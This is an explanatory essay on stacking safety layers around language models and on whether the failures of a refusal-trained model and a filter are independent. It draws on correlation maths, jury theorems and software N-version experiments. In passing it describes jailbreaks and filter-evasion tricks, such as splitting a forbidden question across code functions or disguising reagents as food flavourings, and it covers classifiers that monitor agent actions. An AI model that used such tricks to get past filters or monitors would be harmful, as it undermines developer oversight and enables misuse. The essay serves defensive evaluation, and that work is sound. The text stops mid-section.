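# When a safety filter and a model trained to refuse fail together

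## A model trained to refuse, and a filter around it

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can explain how to break into a computer network as fluently as how to bake bread. Developers forbid harmful uses and enforce the ban in two ways. They train the model to refuse certain requests. This trained-in constraint is a disposition stored in the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. They also put an external filter around the model, a separate component that reads inputs or outputs and can block them. OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading developers, use both. Engineers call this defence in depth. Each defence is a layer, the layers form a stack, and harm gets through only if every layer misses it.

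A second layer helps if it catches anything the first lets through. How much it helps is harder to say, because that depends on whether the two layers tend to fail on the same requests.

### How a model learns to refuse

A model trained only to predict text does not refuse requests consistently, so developers train it to refuse in later rounds. The standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, starts with people rating the model's answers. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those ratings, and developers then train the first model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. Dung and Mai (2025) describe the safety rationale in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, which is that harmless answers become more probable if raters consistently reward them. In a common variant, an AI system rates the answers by following a written set of rules,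 often called a constitution.

This training gives the model a tendency to refuse, and people can find wordings, called jailbreaks, that get around it. Developers respond by generating jailbreaks themselves and training the model to refuse those too. OpenAI's post *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra answered the other 8.5%, which it should have refused.

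Training can also overshoot and cause false alarms, where the model refuses harmless requests. Developers have some control over what a model refuses. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from accounts that look risky than from others.

### What a filter reads

An input filter checks the request before the model responds. An output filter checks the answer, often piece by piece while the model is still writing it. Either can be a text guard, a language model that labels text as safe or unsafe.

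A filter that reads only one side of a conversation can miss attacks. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, gives examples. An attacker can scatter a forbidden question over several functions in a piece of code and ask the model to put it back together, so the input filter reads only harmless fragments. Or the attacker can have the model refer to chemical reagents as food flavourings, so the text reaching the output filter looks like a recipe. The paper therefore uses an exchange filter, which reads the answer alongside the request that produced it.

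Models increasingly act as agents, running programs and operating other software on a user's behalf. A filter around an agent has to check the actions it proposes. For Astra, OpenAI runs classifiers (programs that sort inputs into categories) over the model's written reasoning and actions, and these automatically stop activity that looks unauthorised. A developer can also use an LLM judge, a language model instructed to decide whether an action should go ahead, or a rule layer, which applies fixed patterns or permissions and contains no learned model.

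A filter can also be a probe, which is a small classifier that reads the protected model's activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes as it processes text. The model computes these numbers anyway, so a probe takes very little extra compute to run. The description "a filter *around* a model" fits a probe less well, because a probe reads what happens inside the model.

### Thresholds, misses and false alarms

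A learned filter usually gives each request a score and blocks those that score above a threshold the developer sets. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful requests but also blocks more harmless ones. No filter separates the two groups perfectly, so every threshold lets some harmful requests through, blocks some harmless ones, or does both.

People tend to set the false-alarm rate first. Cunningham and colleagues set their exchange filter to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real exchanges with a chatbot. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, an experimental study of seven stacked defences, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) set every defence that had a threshold to block 1% of 805 general instructions. The miss rate depends on that setting, so one filter can have many miss rates, and a miss rate quoted without its false-alarm rate is not very informative.

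Developers work this way round because a filter reads everybody's traffic, nearly all of it innocent. Anthropic's earlier system refused 0.38% of production traffic, and Cunningham and colleagues say that this rate, together with the computing cost, limited its use. Their newer system flags 0.05%. On a million exchanges that is the difference between 3,800 interruptions and 500. (A few of the flagged exchanges may really be harmful, so these are not pure false-alarm rates, but they should be close.)

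### The multiplication argument

Spelled out, the arithmetic case for stacking has three premises.

1. Each layer misses a known share of harmful requests. Say, with invented numbers, that the model answers 10% of them and the filter lets 10% of them pass.
2. The misses are independent. Knowing that the model has answered a harmful request does not change the probability that the filter misses it.
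3. Harm needs both layers to miss.

The stack then misses 10% of 10%, which is 1%. Of 1,000 harmful requests, the model answers 100. By the second premise, the filter has the same miss rate on those 100 as on the rest, so it misses ten of them. For any number of layers with miss rates $m_1, m_2, \dots$, the joint miss rate is the product $\prod_i m_i$. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the rule in this form, including the condition of independence, after a complaint that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth".

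The first premise needs care, because a miss rate is always measured on a particular set of requests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model, explains that the company built its fixed set of jailbreak prompts using attacker models instructed to break earlier models. Low refusal rates from those earlier models on that set were therefore to be expected, and OpenAI says that they do not represent performance on real traffic. Multiplying two miss rates requires both to come from the same requests, so a model's rate on hard jailbreaks cannot be meaningfully combined with a filter's rate on ordinary harmful questions.

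The third premise holds where the filter can block an answer before the user sees it, or an action before it takes effect. It does not hold for every layer that developers list. OpenAI's list for Astra includes offline detection, which works after the fact. That may help the company act against an account, but it cannot take back an answer already delivered, so it should not be included in this product.

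The second premise matters most, and testing each layer separately cannot support it. Suppose the filter misses exactly the 100 requests that the model answers. Each layer still has a miss rate of 10% when measured separately, but the two together also miss 10%. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's formal version, multiplying the miss rates is correct only in the special case where the correlation between the two layers' failures is zero.

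Stacking layers reduces misses but also increases false alarms, because the stack stops any request that any one layer stops. Two layers that each stop 1% of harmless requests will together stop almost 2% if their false alarms are independent.

### Slices with holes

The usual image for layered protections is the Swiss cheese model, from James Reason's work on accidents. Each protection is a slice of cheese, its holes are the conditions in which it fails, and an accident happens when the holes in all the slices line up. The model suits this question because the position of the holes matters as well as their size, so two slices with small holes in the same place protect no better than one.

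Sources differ on what counts as a separate layer of defense. *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) treats a language model as a single layer that needs other safeguards around it, however robust safety training makes it. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, a page that was online by July 2025, describes several kinds of safety training as multiple layers. Counting the model as one layer seems safer for anyone who multiplies the layers' failure rates to estimate how often they all fail together, because every round of training acts on the same set of parameters, and a jailbreak that defeats the finished model has defeated them all.

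### What developers claim for their layers

Developers often appeal to defence in depth, mostly in modest terms. The same OpenAI page states "We stack interventions to create safety through redundancy" and explains that "all of them would need to fail for a safety incident to occur", which is the third premise. It adds that each safeguard has "unique strengths and gaps" and that stacking them makes an attack less likely to slip through. This goes slightly beyond redundancy, since it implies that the gaps are not all in the same place. OpenAI does not make the much stronger claim that they are statistically independent.

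OpenAI's 2026 documents are similar. *Path to Astra* lists the layers against misuse (refusals, classifiers, offline detection) but does not quantify their combined effect. The jailbreak results in the system card come from the model without the production safeguards. OpenAI warns, in substance, that they measure "only one layer" of the stack, and adds that the classifiers make a successful jailbreak much harder. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls the model's alignment "the primary lever" against misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that departs from what its developers and users intend, and calls monitoring "an additional layer of protection". In July 2026, after incidents with a long-running model, OpenAI wrote that it had rebuilt its safety system "around defense in depth and trajectory-level monitoring". Trajectory-level monitoring covers an agent's whole sequence of steps.

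Others also appeal to defence in depth. Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic mention, without elaborating, that an exchange filter could complement an output filter "for defense-in-depth". Dung and Mai report that Google DeepMind appeals to the framework when discussing misuse in a 2025 paper on technical safety. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtering dangerous material out of training data, describes "multiple layers of redundant safeguards" as a common strategy in safety-critical settings. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert assessment led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes developers as adopting defence in depth "to limit the impact of individual safeguard failures".

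All of these are claims of redundancy. They are true whenever the second layer catches something the first let through, even if the two layers' failures overlap heavily. General descriptions of defence in depth sometimes call the layers "independent", which causes some confusion. The word may mean only that each layer works without the other, so the filter can still block a request when the model fails to refuse it. Layers that are independent in this sense can still fail on the same request.

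The stronger claim has defenders. According to Alotaibi and Ahmed, Verma and colleagues (2025) explicitly justify stacking defences by saying that their mistakes are likely to be uncorrelated. More often, Alotaibi and Ahmed say, writers who combine safeguards infer that the safeguards fail differently because their mechanisms look different, without measuring the failures.

### Ten techniques, two extremes

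Dung and Mai show how much correlation between failures matters by comparing a single safety technique that fails 1% of the time with a stack of ten that each fail 10% of the time. If a catastrophe requires all ten to fail, and they fail independently, the stack fails once in ten billion cases. If they always fail together, the stack fails 10% of the time. Nine of the ten then add nothing, and the single technique with the 1% failure rate would be ten times safer.

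They conclude that a technique that fails often, but in different cases from other techniques, can be more worth researching than a reliable one that fails in the same cases. Suppose a model answers 10% of harmful requests. If a filter misses only 5% of harmful requests, but the model answers all of those, then 5% get past both. If a filter misses 20%, independently of the model, only 2% get past both.

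Dung and Mai compare seven methods for making AI systems safe against seven failure modes, or conditions under which a method has a non-negligible chance of failing. Two of the methods, training on AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation (in which a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model), are vulnerable to the same six failure modes. Training on human feedback is vulnerable to five of those six. All but one of the seven methods are vulnerable to the failure mode in which a system carries its safety training over to new situations in dangerous ways.

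Dung and Mai reach these judgements by argument and call them exploratory, and two defences that share a failure mode may still not miss the same requests. Their comparison also doesn't cover a filter around a model trained to refuse. It includes only methods that work through training and design, not monitoring, so their table has a row for refusal training's main method but none for a filter. They call the omitted approaches promising additions to a stack because they differ importantly from the methods in the table. This again infers where a defence fails from how it works, and for a filter around a model trained to refuse, that inference needs to be checked on actual requests.

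## What it means for two layers' errors to be independent

The second premise of the multiplication argument is that a miss by the model does not change the chance of a miss by the filter. A developer can check this by running both layers on the same set of, say, 1,000 harmful requests and counting how many both miss, how many only the model misses, how many only the filter misses, and how many neither misses.

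### The joint miss rate

Let $p_1$ be the share of harmful requests that the model answers and $p_2$ the share that the filter misses. However the two are related, it is always true that

$$P(\text{both miss}) = p_1 \times P(\text{filter misses} \mid \text{model answers}).$$

The last factor is the filter's miss rate on the harmful requests the model would answer, which equals one minus its recall on answered requests. The multiplication argument replaces this factor with $p_2$, the filter's miss rate on all harmful requests.

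If the misses aren't independent, the size of the error depends on their correlation, phi ($\phi$). Alotaibi and Ahmed give the exact relation:

$$P(\text{both miss}) = p_1 p_2 + \phi\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

Phi is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation coefficient, calculated after writing 1 for each miss and 0 for each catch. If both layers miss $a$ requests, only the model misses $b$, only the filter misses $c$ and neither misses $d$, then, as Weisstein, in *Phi Coefficient*, defines it,

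$$\phi = \frac{ad-bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}}.$$

The joint-rate formula assumes nothing about how the layers work. It just rearranges the definition of correlation.

If each layer misses 10% of harmful requests, the square root is 0.09, so the joint miss rate is 1% plus 9% times phi.

| Phi | Missed by both, of 1,000 | Filter's recall on answered requests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 90% |
| 0.3 | 37 | 63% |
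| 1 | 100 | 0% |

With a phi correlation of 0.3, nearly four times as much harm gets through as the multiplication argument predicts. That ratio grows as the layers get better. If each layer misses 1%, multiplication predicts one joint failure in 10,000 requests, while a phi of 0.3 gives about 31.

The correlated filter is still worth having. In the middle row, it stops 63 of the 100 harmful requests that the model answers. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that positive correlation reduces the benefit of a second layer but removes it only if the overlap is complete.

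Phi can also be negative, which means the layers tend to miss different requests. If two layers each miss 10% and never miss the same request, phi is about −0.11 and nothing gets past both. This is the best case for a stack, better than independence, because each layer catches everything the other misses.

### Where phi misleads

Phi can only reach 1 if the two layers have the same miss rate. Suppose the model answers 100 of 1,000 harmful requests and the filter misses only ten, all of which are among those 100. The overlap is as large as it can be, but the filter catches the other 90 requests that the model answers, so the two sets of misses don't match. For $p_1 \le p_2$, the largest possible value is

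$$\phi_{\max} = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_2)}{p_2(1-p_1)}},$$

which is about 0.30 here. So for this pair a phi of 0.30 means that the overlap is complete, and for the pair in the table it means that 37 of the filter's 100 misses are also the model's. This makes raw values hard to compare between pairs. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, a study of filters for the actions of AI agents, therefore reports phi divided by its maximum alongside phi itself.

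Now consider a filter that never fires. It misses every harmful request, so learning that the model has answered one doesn't change the probability that the filter misses it, which is 100% either way. Its misses are therefore independent of every other layer's misses. The multiplication argument even gives the right answer for it, since 10% of 100% is 10%. But the filter is useless. (Strictly, phi is undefined in this case rather than zero, because the formula divides by zero. The numerator, $ad-bc$, is zero too.)

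A filter that blocks nine in ten requests at random makes errors that are independent of the model's. If the model alone misses 10% of harmful requests, adding this filter would cut the joint miss rate to 1%, but it would also block 90% of harmless requests. A developer can multiply the miss rates of independent layers, but independence doesn't show that those rates are good.

Phi also breaks down at the other extreme, when a layer hardly ever misses. This is why Alotaibi and Ahmed chose a weakly aligned model, Vicuna-7B, as their main test subject. With a model that resists almost every attack, several layers would have had miss rates near zero, leaving too few failures to correlate.

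### Separate, dissimilar and accurate layers

A model and a filter may make the same errors even if the filter runs on its own server, so we can't infer that their errors are independent just because they run separately. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), which covers the mathematics of group decisions, calls a version of this inference "a tempting mistake". Voters who never speak to each other are causally independent, because no vote influences another, but they may still make the same errors if they have all heard the same lying witness.

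Two layers that work differently can still make correlated errors if they share an origin. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020) describes a recognised correlation between the sound "du" in Latin and "erk" in Armenian, as in *duo* and *erku*, the words for "two". The sounds have nothing obvious in common, but they are correlated because both languages descend from Proto-Indo-European. Conversely, two filters with the same design could miss quite different requests if one had learned only about chemistry and the other only about hacking.

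Accuracy is also different from independence. A lower miss rate is good in itself, but it doesn't show how much a layer will add to a stack. Yang tested a rule layer and several LLM judges on 560 agent actions that should be blocked. Adding a pack of rules about cloud computing cut the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, counting actions referred to a human as misses. Yang then added each version of the rule layer to stacks of three judges and counted how many of the judges' joint misses it caught. Summed over the four possible trios of judges, the total was 86 with or without the cloud rules, because other layers already caught everything the new rules caught. A crude blocklist of 50 patterns missed 85.7% of the actions when used alone, but it still caught nine of the trios' joint misses, summed the same way.

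### Common causes

Two layers can fail together even if neither influences the other. The standard philosophical explanation is the common cause principle from Hans Reichenbach's *The Direction of Time* (1956). As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the principle says that if two events occur together more often than chance would predict, and neither causes the other, they have a common cause that accounts for the correlation.

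The common cause $C$ makes each event, $A$ and $B$, more likely, and it also "screens off" one from the other:

$$P(A \text{ and } B \mid C) = P(A \mid C)\,P(B \mid C),$$

with the same equation holding when $C$ is absent. In other words, once we know whether $C$ occurred, learning about $A$ tells us nothing more about $B$. A falling barometer is a sign of a storm because a drop in air pressure causes both. Someone who already knows that the pressure has dropped learns nothing more about the storm from the barometer.

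Reichenbach's own example is a travelling theatre troupe whose leading man and leading lady often fall ill on the same night, because they eat at the same restaurants. The encyclopedia supplies numbers. The food is tainted on 10% of nights. Each actor falls ill with probability 80% if it is tainted and 10% if it isn't, and given the state of the food, one actor's illness has no bearing on the other's. Overall, each actor is ill on 17% of nights. Multiplication would have both ill on 2.9% of nights. In fact both are ill on 7.3%:

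$$0.1 \times 0.8^2 + 0.9 \times 0.1^2 = 0.073.$$

The same arithmetic works for a stack. Suppose 10% of harmful requests are in a language that neither layer handles well, and each layer misses 80% of those and 10% of the rest. Each layer then misses 17% overall, both miss 7.3%, and phi is about 0.31, although the layers exchange no information. About 88% of the joint failures are requests in that language, so a developer who read the joint failures would have a good chance of spotting the common cause.

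Errors in real layers will usually have more than one common cause. A developer who controls for language may find that the misses are still correlated because, for example, both layers also struggle with very long requests. Conditioning on one common cause leaves any correlation that another produces, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. *Common Confusions Involving the Common Cause Principle*, a supplement to a different entry in the encyclopedia, warns that not every common cause screens off its effects from each other.

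Philosophers dispute whether the principle holds universally, and the best-known difficulty comes from quantum mechanics, but this matters little for filters. It matters more that the principle applies only when neither event causes the other, because the model's behaviour directly affects the text an output filter has to classify.

### One request and all requests

There are two senses in which the layers might be independent, and the multiplication argument needs the harder one to satisfy.

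Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model may refuse a request once and answer it the next time. Let $m(r)$ be the probability that the model answers request $r$, and $f(r)$ the probability that the filter misses it. If the layers run separately, with no shared source of randomness, the probability that both fail on this request is $m(r) \times f(r)$. This property is called independence given the request, and it is easy to achieve.

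But a developer who multiplies two overall miss rates is multiplying averages across many requests. The actual joint rate is the average of the products:

$$E[m(r)f(r)] = E[m(r)]\,E[f(r)] + \mathrm{Cov}(m(r), f(r)).$$

The covariance is positive if the requests that the model is more likely to answer also tend to be the ones that the filter is more likely to miss, as happens when some requests are harder for both. Multiplying the two layers' error rates gives the rate at which both fail only if the covariance is zero, which means that their errors are independent over all requests. Running the layers separately does not ensure this independence.

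Two layers' errors can be independent given the request and still coincide over all requests. Suppose the layers are identical copies of a filter that always returns the same verdict on the same request. For any given request, each copy is certain to miss it or certain to catch it, so their errors are trivially independent given the request. But over all requests the two copies miss exactly the same ones, so the second catches nothing that the first misses.

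In section 265 of the *Philosophical Investigations*, Ludwig Wittgenstein discusses someone who tries to check their memory of a train's departure time by picturing the timetable. He argues that the picture can't confirm the memory if there is no way to test whether the picture is itself correct, because to justify something is to appeal to something independent of it. He compares this to buying several copies of the morning paper to make sure that what it prints is true. The copies are separate objects, and the buyer can read each one without looking at the others, but they all contain the same errors. A different newspaper would be a better check, unless both papers had printed the same agency report.

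### What jury theorems require

Philosophers and political scientists have studied the same problem in groups of voters. Condorcet's jury theorem (1785) concerns a majority vote on a question with one right answer. If the voters are independent and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the majority's probability of being right rises toward 100% as the group grows. In *Independent Opinions?*, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013) ask what "independent" has to mean in this theorem and what would have to cause people's opinions for them to be independent.

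Whether two layers' errors are independent usually depends on how often both are wrong about the same cases, not on how often they agree overall. Competent jurors tend to agree because they are responding to the same fact, whether the defendant is guilty. Two good layers will likewise agree about nearly all ordinary traffic, and this is no cause for concern.

The usual reading of Condorcet's theorem therefore requires independence given the correct answer, which Dietrich and Spiekermann call state-conditional independence. They show that it holds if no opinion influences another and the correct answer is the only common cause of the opinions. For a stack, the correct answer is whether the request is harmful. A miss rate counts only harmful requests, so it is already conditional on the correct answer. For a model and a filter, the second condition means that harmfulness is the only thing about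 a request that affects both layers. This is very hard to believe, since a request's language, length and topic could all affect both.

To address this, Dietrich and Spiekermann condition on the common causes as well as on the correct answer. The resulting assumption, which they call problem-conditional independence, is much easier to defend, but it leads to a more pessimistic theorem. Suppose that on easy problems each voter is right with some probability above one half, and that on hard problems, such as those with misleading evidence, each is wrong with that same probability. As the group grows, the probability of a correct majority approaches the share of problems that are easy, because adding voters makes a wrong majority more likely on the hard ones.

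The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a tension between independence and competence. As we hold more facts about a case fixed, it becomes more plausible that the voters' remaining errors are independent, but less plausible that the voters are competent in every such case.

These theorems don't directly give a stack's miss rate, because they concern majority votes, and in a stack one layer can block a request by itself. The same tension arises, though. Suppose a developer stacks ten of the layers described earlier, which each miss 80% of requests in a difficult language and 10% of the rest. Multiplying the average miss rate of 17% ten times predicts about one joint failure in 50 million requests. But in the difficult language all ten layers miss together 10.7% of the time ($0.8^{10}$), and these requests are a tenth of the total, so the true rate is about 1.1%. The developer can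 reasonably claim that the layers are independent given the language, but must then use the 80% miss rate for that language instead of the 17% average.

### Which requests?

Whether two layers' errors are independent depends on the population of requests, as each layer's miss rate does. Yang's rule layer missed 6.1% of the harmful actions in one collection and 52.9% in another that covered areas its rules did not target.

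The mix of requests can change phi even if the layers stay the same, so a claim that two layers fail independently is incomplete unless it specifies the requests. Suppose the model misses 19% of harmful requests written as code and 1% of those written in a rare language, while the filter misses 1% and 19%, and the misses are independent within each kind. Phi is zero when the layers are tested on either kind alone. On an even mix, each layer misses 10% of requests, but only 0.19% get past both, and phi is about −0.09. If both layers instead missed 19% of the code requests and 1% of the rare-language ones, 1.81% of the same mix would get past both, and phi would be about +0.09.

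This matters more when attackers choose what to send. An attacker who finds a kind of request that both layers miss can send only that kind, and the average over ordinary misuse then has little bearing on what gets through. Yang tested no adaptive attacker and warns that the study's correlations describe the collections it used, not the worst case.

Both layers also have to receive the same prompt, because the joint-rate formula describes single prompts that get past both. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that attacking each defence separately produces a different prompt for each. Two defences might each let through a prompt asking for instructions for making a weapon, while each would catch the prompt that got past the other.

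### False alarms

For false alarms the logic reverses, because any one layer can stop a harmless request. If the layers stop shares $q_1$ and $q_2$ of harmless requests, the stack stops

$$q_1 + q_2 - P(\text{both stop it}).$$

The more the two layers' false alarms overlap, the fewer harmless requests the stack stops. A programmer who asks how to kill a frozen process is blocked whether one layer misreads the question or both do. Suppose each layer stops 1% of harmless requests. Out of a million such requests, the stack stops 10,000 if the layers always err together, about 16,900 if their false alarms have a correlation of 0.3, and 19,900 if their false alarms are independent.

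Adding a layer that errs differently from the others therefore tends to block more harmful requests, but also more harmless ones. A fair comparison between one layer and two should hold the total false-alarm rate fixed. To keep that rate at 1% with two equally strict layers whose false alarms are independent, the developer has to set each to block about 0.5% of harmless requests. Each layer will then usually miss more harmful requests than it did at 1%, which offsets part of the gain from adding the second layer.

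The two correlations needn't be equal, since one describes errors on harmful requests and the other describes errors on harmless ones. Ideally, the two layers would miss different harmful requests and raise false alarms on the same harmless ones. Developers have no general reason to expect such a pair, and they can't infer the overlap in false alarms directly from the overlap in misses.

A developer also can't always calculate the total error rate from tests of the separate layers. These formulas assume that each layer receives the same input, but the layers in a deployed stack often run in sequence, and one that rewrites or adds to a prompt changes what the next one receives. Alotaibi and Ahmed estimated from separate measurements that their stack of seven defences would refuse 60% of harmless test requests, but the assembled stack refused 83%.

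## Why separately built layers fail on the same hard cases

Software engineers faced this problem decades before anyone put a filter around a language model. Extra copies of a program repeat its mistakes. N-version programming, which dates from the late 1970s, is meant to avoid this. Several teams write a program to the same specification without talking to each other, and the system runs every version on each input and uses the majority answer. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) describes a recent revival of interest in the method, now that language models have made extra versions cheap to write.

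A model published in 1985 shows that even perfectly isolated teams can produce versions of a program whose failures are related. Multiplying the versions' failure rates, as people had hoped to do, therefore may not give the chance that they all fail together.

### Difficulty and its variance

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, consider the population of programs that different programmers might write to a specification. For each input $x$, let $\theta(x)$ be the share of those programs that fail on it. Later writers call this the difficulty of $x$. Eckhardt and Lee model developing two versions independently as drawing two programs at random from this population, with neither draw affecting the other.

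The same definitions work for safety layers. Let $\theta(x)$ be the probability that a layer of a given kind misses harmful request $x$. Two independently developed layers both miss that request with probability $\theta(x)^2$, so over all harmful requests the joint miss rate is

$$E[\theta^2] = (E[\theta])^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta).$$

The first term is the product of the two miss rates, which is the joint failure rate the multiplication argument predicts. The second is the variance of difficulty across requests. A variance can't be negative, and this one is zero only if every request is equally difficult (ignoring requests that never arrive). Otherwise, layers of the same kind will on average fail together more often than multiplication predicts, even if their developers work completely separately.

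Suppose 90% of harmful requests are easy and a layer misses each with probability 0.02, while the other 10% are hard and it misses each with probability 0.5. Each layer's overall miss rate is

$$0.9 \times 0.02 + 0.1 \times 0.5 = 6.8\%.$$

Multiplication predicts a joint miss rate of 0.46%. The true rate is

$$0.9 \times 0.02^2 + 0.1 \times 0.5^2 = 2.5\%,$$

more than five times as high. Nearly all of the joint misses (about 99%) are hard requests.

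*Modelling software design diversity*, a review of this research by Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), explains the result by noting that if we don't know which request came in, a miss suggests it was probably a hard one. In the example, once the first layer has missed a request, the probability that the request is hard rises from 10% to 74%, and the probability that the second layer also misses it rises from 6.8% to 37%.

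Even very good layers can fail together. Eckhardt and Lee point out that low difficulty doesn't imply independence, because the dependence comes from how much difficulty varies. If both layers halved their miss rates on every request, missing 1% of easy ones and 25% of hard ones, the joint miss rate would fall to 0.63%, but it would still be more than five times the product of their individual miss rates.

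In this example, improving both layers on hard requests also lowers the joint miss rate far more than improving them on easy ones. If developers eliminated every miss on easy requests, each layer's miss rate would fall from 6.8% to 5%, but the joint rate would fall only from 2.54% to 2.5%. If they instead cut each layer's miss rate on hard requests from 50% to 40%, its overall miss rate would fall less, to 5.8%, but the joint rate would fall to 1.6%.

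Hard cases don't have to be very hard to make redundancy much less effective. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's illustrations, about 99% of inputs cause no program to fail, and even the hardest inputs cause only one program in ten to fail. The average program fails on two inputs in 10,000. If failures were independent, a majority vote among five versions would fail less than once in a billion inputs. With the varying difficulty, reaching that rate takes seventeen versions. Eckhardt and Lee made up these numbers because they had almost no data on real programs, though they thought the general shape was realistic.

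### Two methods with different hard cases

In Eckhardt and Lee's model, both versions come from the same population. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) relaxes this assumption. It allows teams to use different methods, such as different programming languages or testing regimes, and gives each method its own difficulty function. The probability that both versions fail is then the product of their separate failure probabilities plus the covariance of the two difficulty functions, as in the earlier formula for a model and a filter. Unlike a variance, this covariance can be negative, which happens if the requests that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other.

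In the example, suppose 10% of requests are still hard for the filter, and it still misses half of those and 2% of the rest, but its hard requests may differ from the model's. Each layer's miss rate stays at 6.8% however much the two sets of hard requests overlap.

| Share of the filter's hard requests that are also hard for the model | Missed by both, of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 100% | 254 |
| 50% | 138 |
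| 10% | 46 |
| 0% | 23 |

The top row is Eckhardt and Lee's case. A 10% overlap between the two sets of hard requests is what chance would produce, so the covariance is zero and multiplying the layers' failure rates gives the right answer. With no overlap, the stack fails half as often as independence would predict.

The covariance is also zero if just one of the layers finds all requests equally difficult, as a filter that blocks at random does.

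A different method can still be a bad choice if it is much less accurate. A filter that misses 40% of every kind of harmful request fails independently of the model, but 2.7% of harmful requests get past both, slightly more than with two layers of the original kind. If several methods are equally good, Littlewood and Miller proved that a developer should spread the layers across them as evenly as possible. With five layers and three methods, a split of two, two and one is better than three, one and one, if any one layer can stop the harm.

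Littlewood and colleagues think that two methods will always differ in what is difficult for them, which makes Eckhardt and Lee's model the pessimistic extreme for separately developed versions. They are much more doubtful about the optimistic extreme, and see no way to justify assuming a negative covariance in a real application. Littlewood and Miller found a positive correlation in data from ordinary programming. They did find a negative covariance in data from an experiment with deliberately planted errors, but Littlewood and colleagues call that case "rather a contrived one".

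### Twenty-seven programs, one million tests

That data came from the best-known test of the independence assumption, which Knight and Leveson published in 1986 as *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They were worried because engineers were already relying on the assumption. Airbus used two separately written programs to control the slats and flaps on its A310, and Swedish State Railways used two to control signals around Gothenburg.

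Knight and Leveson asked students in graduate and final-year classes to write a program that decides, from simulated radar reflections, whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They got 27 versions, nine from the University of Virginia and eighteen from the University of California at Irvine. All the students worked in Pascal from the same specification, and an earlier experiment had already exposed its ambiguities. They were told not to discuss the project with each other. They could ask questions only by email, so that nobody would pick up a hint in conversation. If a question exposed a general flaw in the specification, the answer went to everyone.

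Each student received fifteen sample inputs with the correct outputs, for debugging. Each finished program then had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson used a different set of 200 for each program, because using the same set for all of them might have removed the faults the programs shared.

Knight and Leveson then ran every version on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million test cases. Each version produced 241 results per input, and it failed on an input if it crashed or if any result differed from the 28th program's. They estimate that a million such inputs represent about twenty years of real use, since most radar scans are uneventful.

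The programs were individually reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, including two inputs on which eight programs failed. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would predict shared failures on about 126 inputs. The difference gives a test statistic of 100.51, well above the 2.33 needed to reject independence at the 99% confidence level.

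The failures of some pairs overlapped completely. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one Irvine program failed on all of them. If the two had failed independently, they would have failed together less than once in the million inputs. Other pairs were close to independent. Another Virginia program and the worst Irvine program failed together fifteen times, and multiplying their failure rates predicts eleven.

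For a stack of two layers, the most relevant figure is the average over all 351 possible pairs, which can be calculated from the published counts. On average, a single program failed on about 700 inputs in a million and a pair failed together on about 13, so a second program would have caught 98% of the first one's failures. But 13 is still about 36 times the roughly 0.4 expected if the programs had failed independently. People have often cited the experiment as a reason not to use diverse versions at all, and Littlewood and colleagues object that this reading is incomplete. They add that the benefit varied a lot, and that some of the possible three-version systems were less reliable than some single programs.

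### Why the programs failed together

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults, and about half involved two or more programs. For example, each program had to check whether three points lie on a straight line. One way is to measure the angle they form at one of the points, which is 0 or 180 degrees if the points are in line. More than one of the students who wrote the programs forgot one of these two cases.

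However, a shared mistake didn't always lead to shared failures. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which isn't true at limited precision. This mistake made each of their programs fail between 71 and 206 times, but it made more than one program fail on the same input only eight times. Conversely, programs could fail together because of different mistakes. In a later article, *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson say that many of the faults behind the coincident failures looked unrelated and were sometimes in different parts of the code. These faults were linked by the computation that the input required. This fits the idea that the difficulty lies partly in the input.

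In 1986 they offered two possible explanations. One is that some parts of a problem are simply harder, so different people get the same parts wrong. When they asked the students which parts had given them the most trouble, the answers were "surprisingly similar". The other is that compilers and testing catch idiosyncratic mistakes but leave the ones that many people make. Both could be true. The second would be a problem for developers who rely on testing to improve each layer, because each layer would miss less, but the layers would have a larger proportion of their remaining misses in common.

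### The criticisms

Most of the criticism came from Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph. They had two main complaints, which Knight and Leveson quote at length in their reply.

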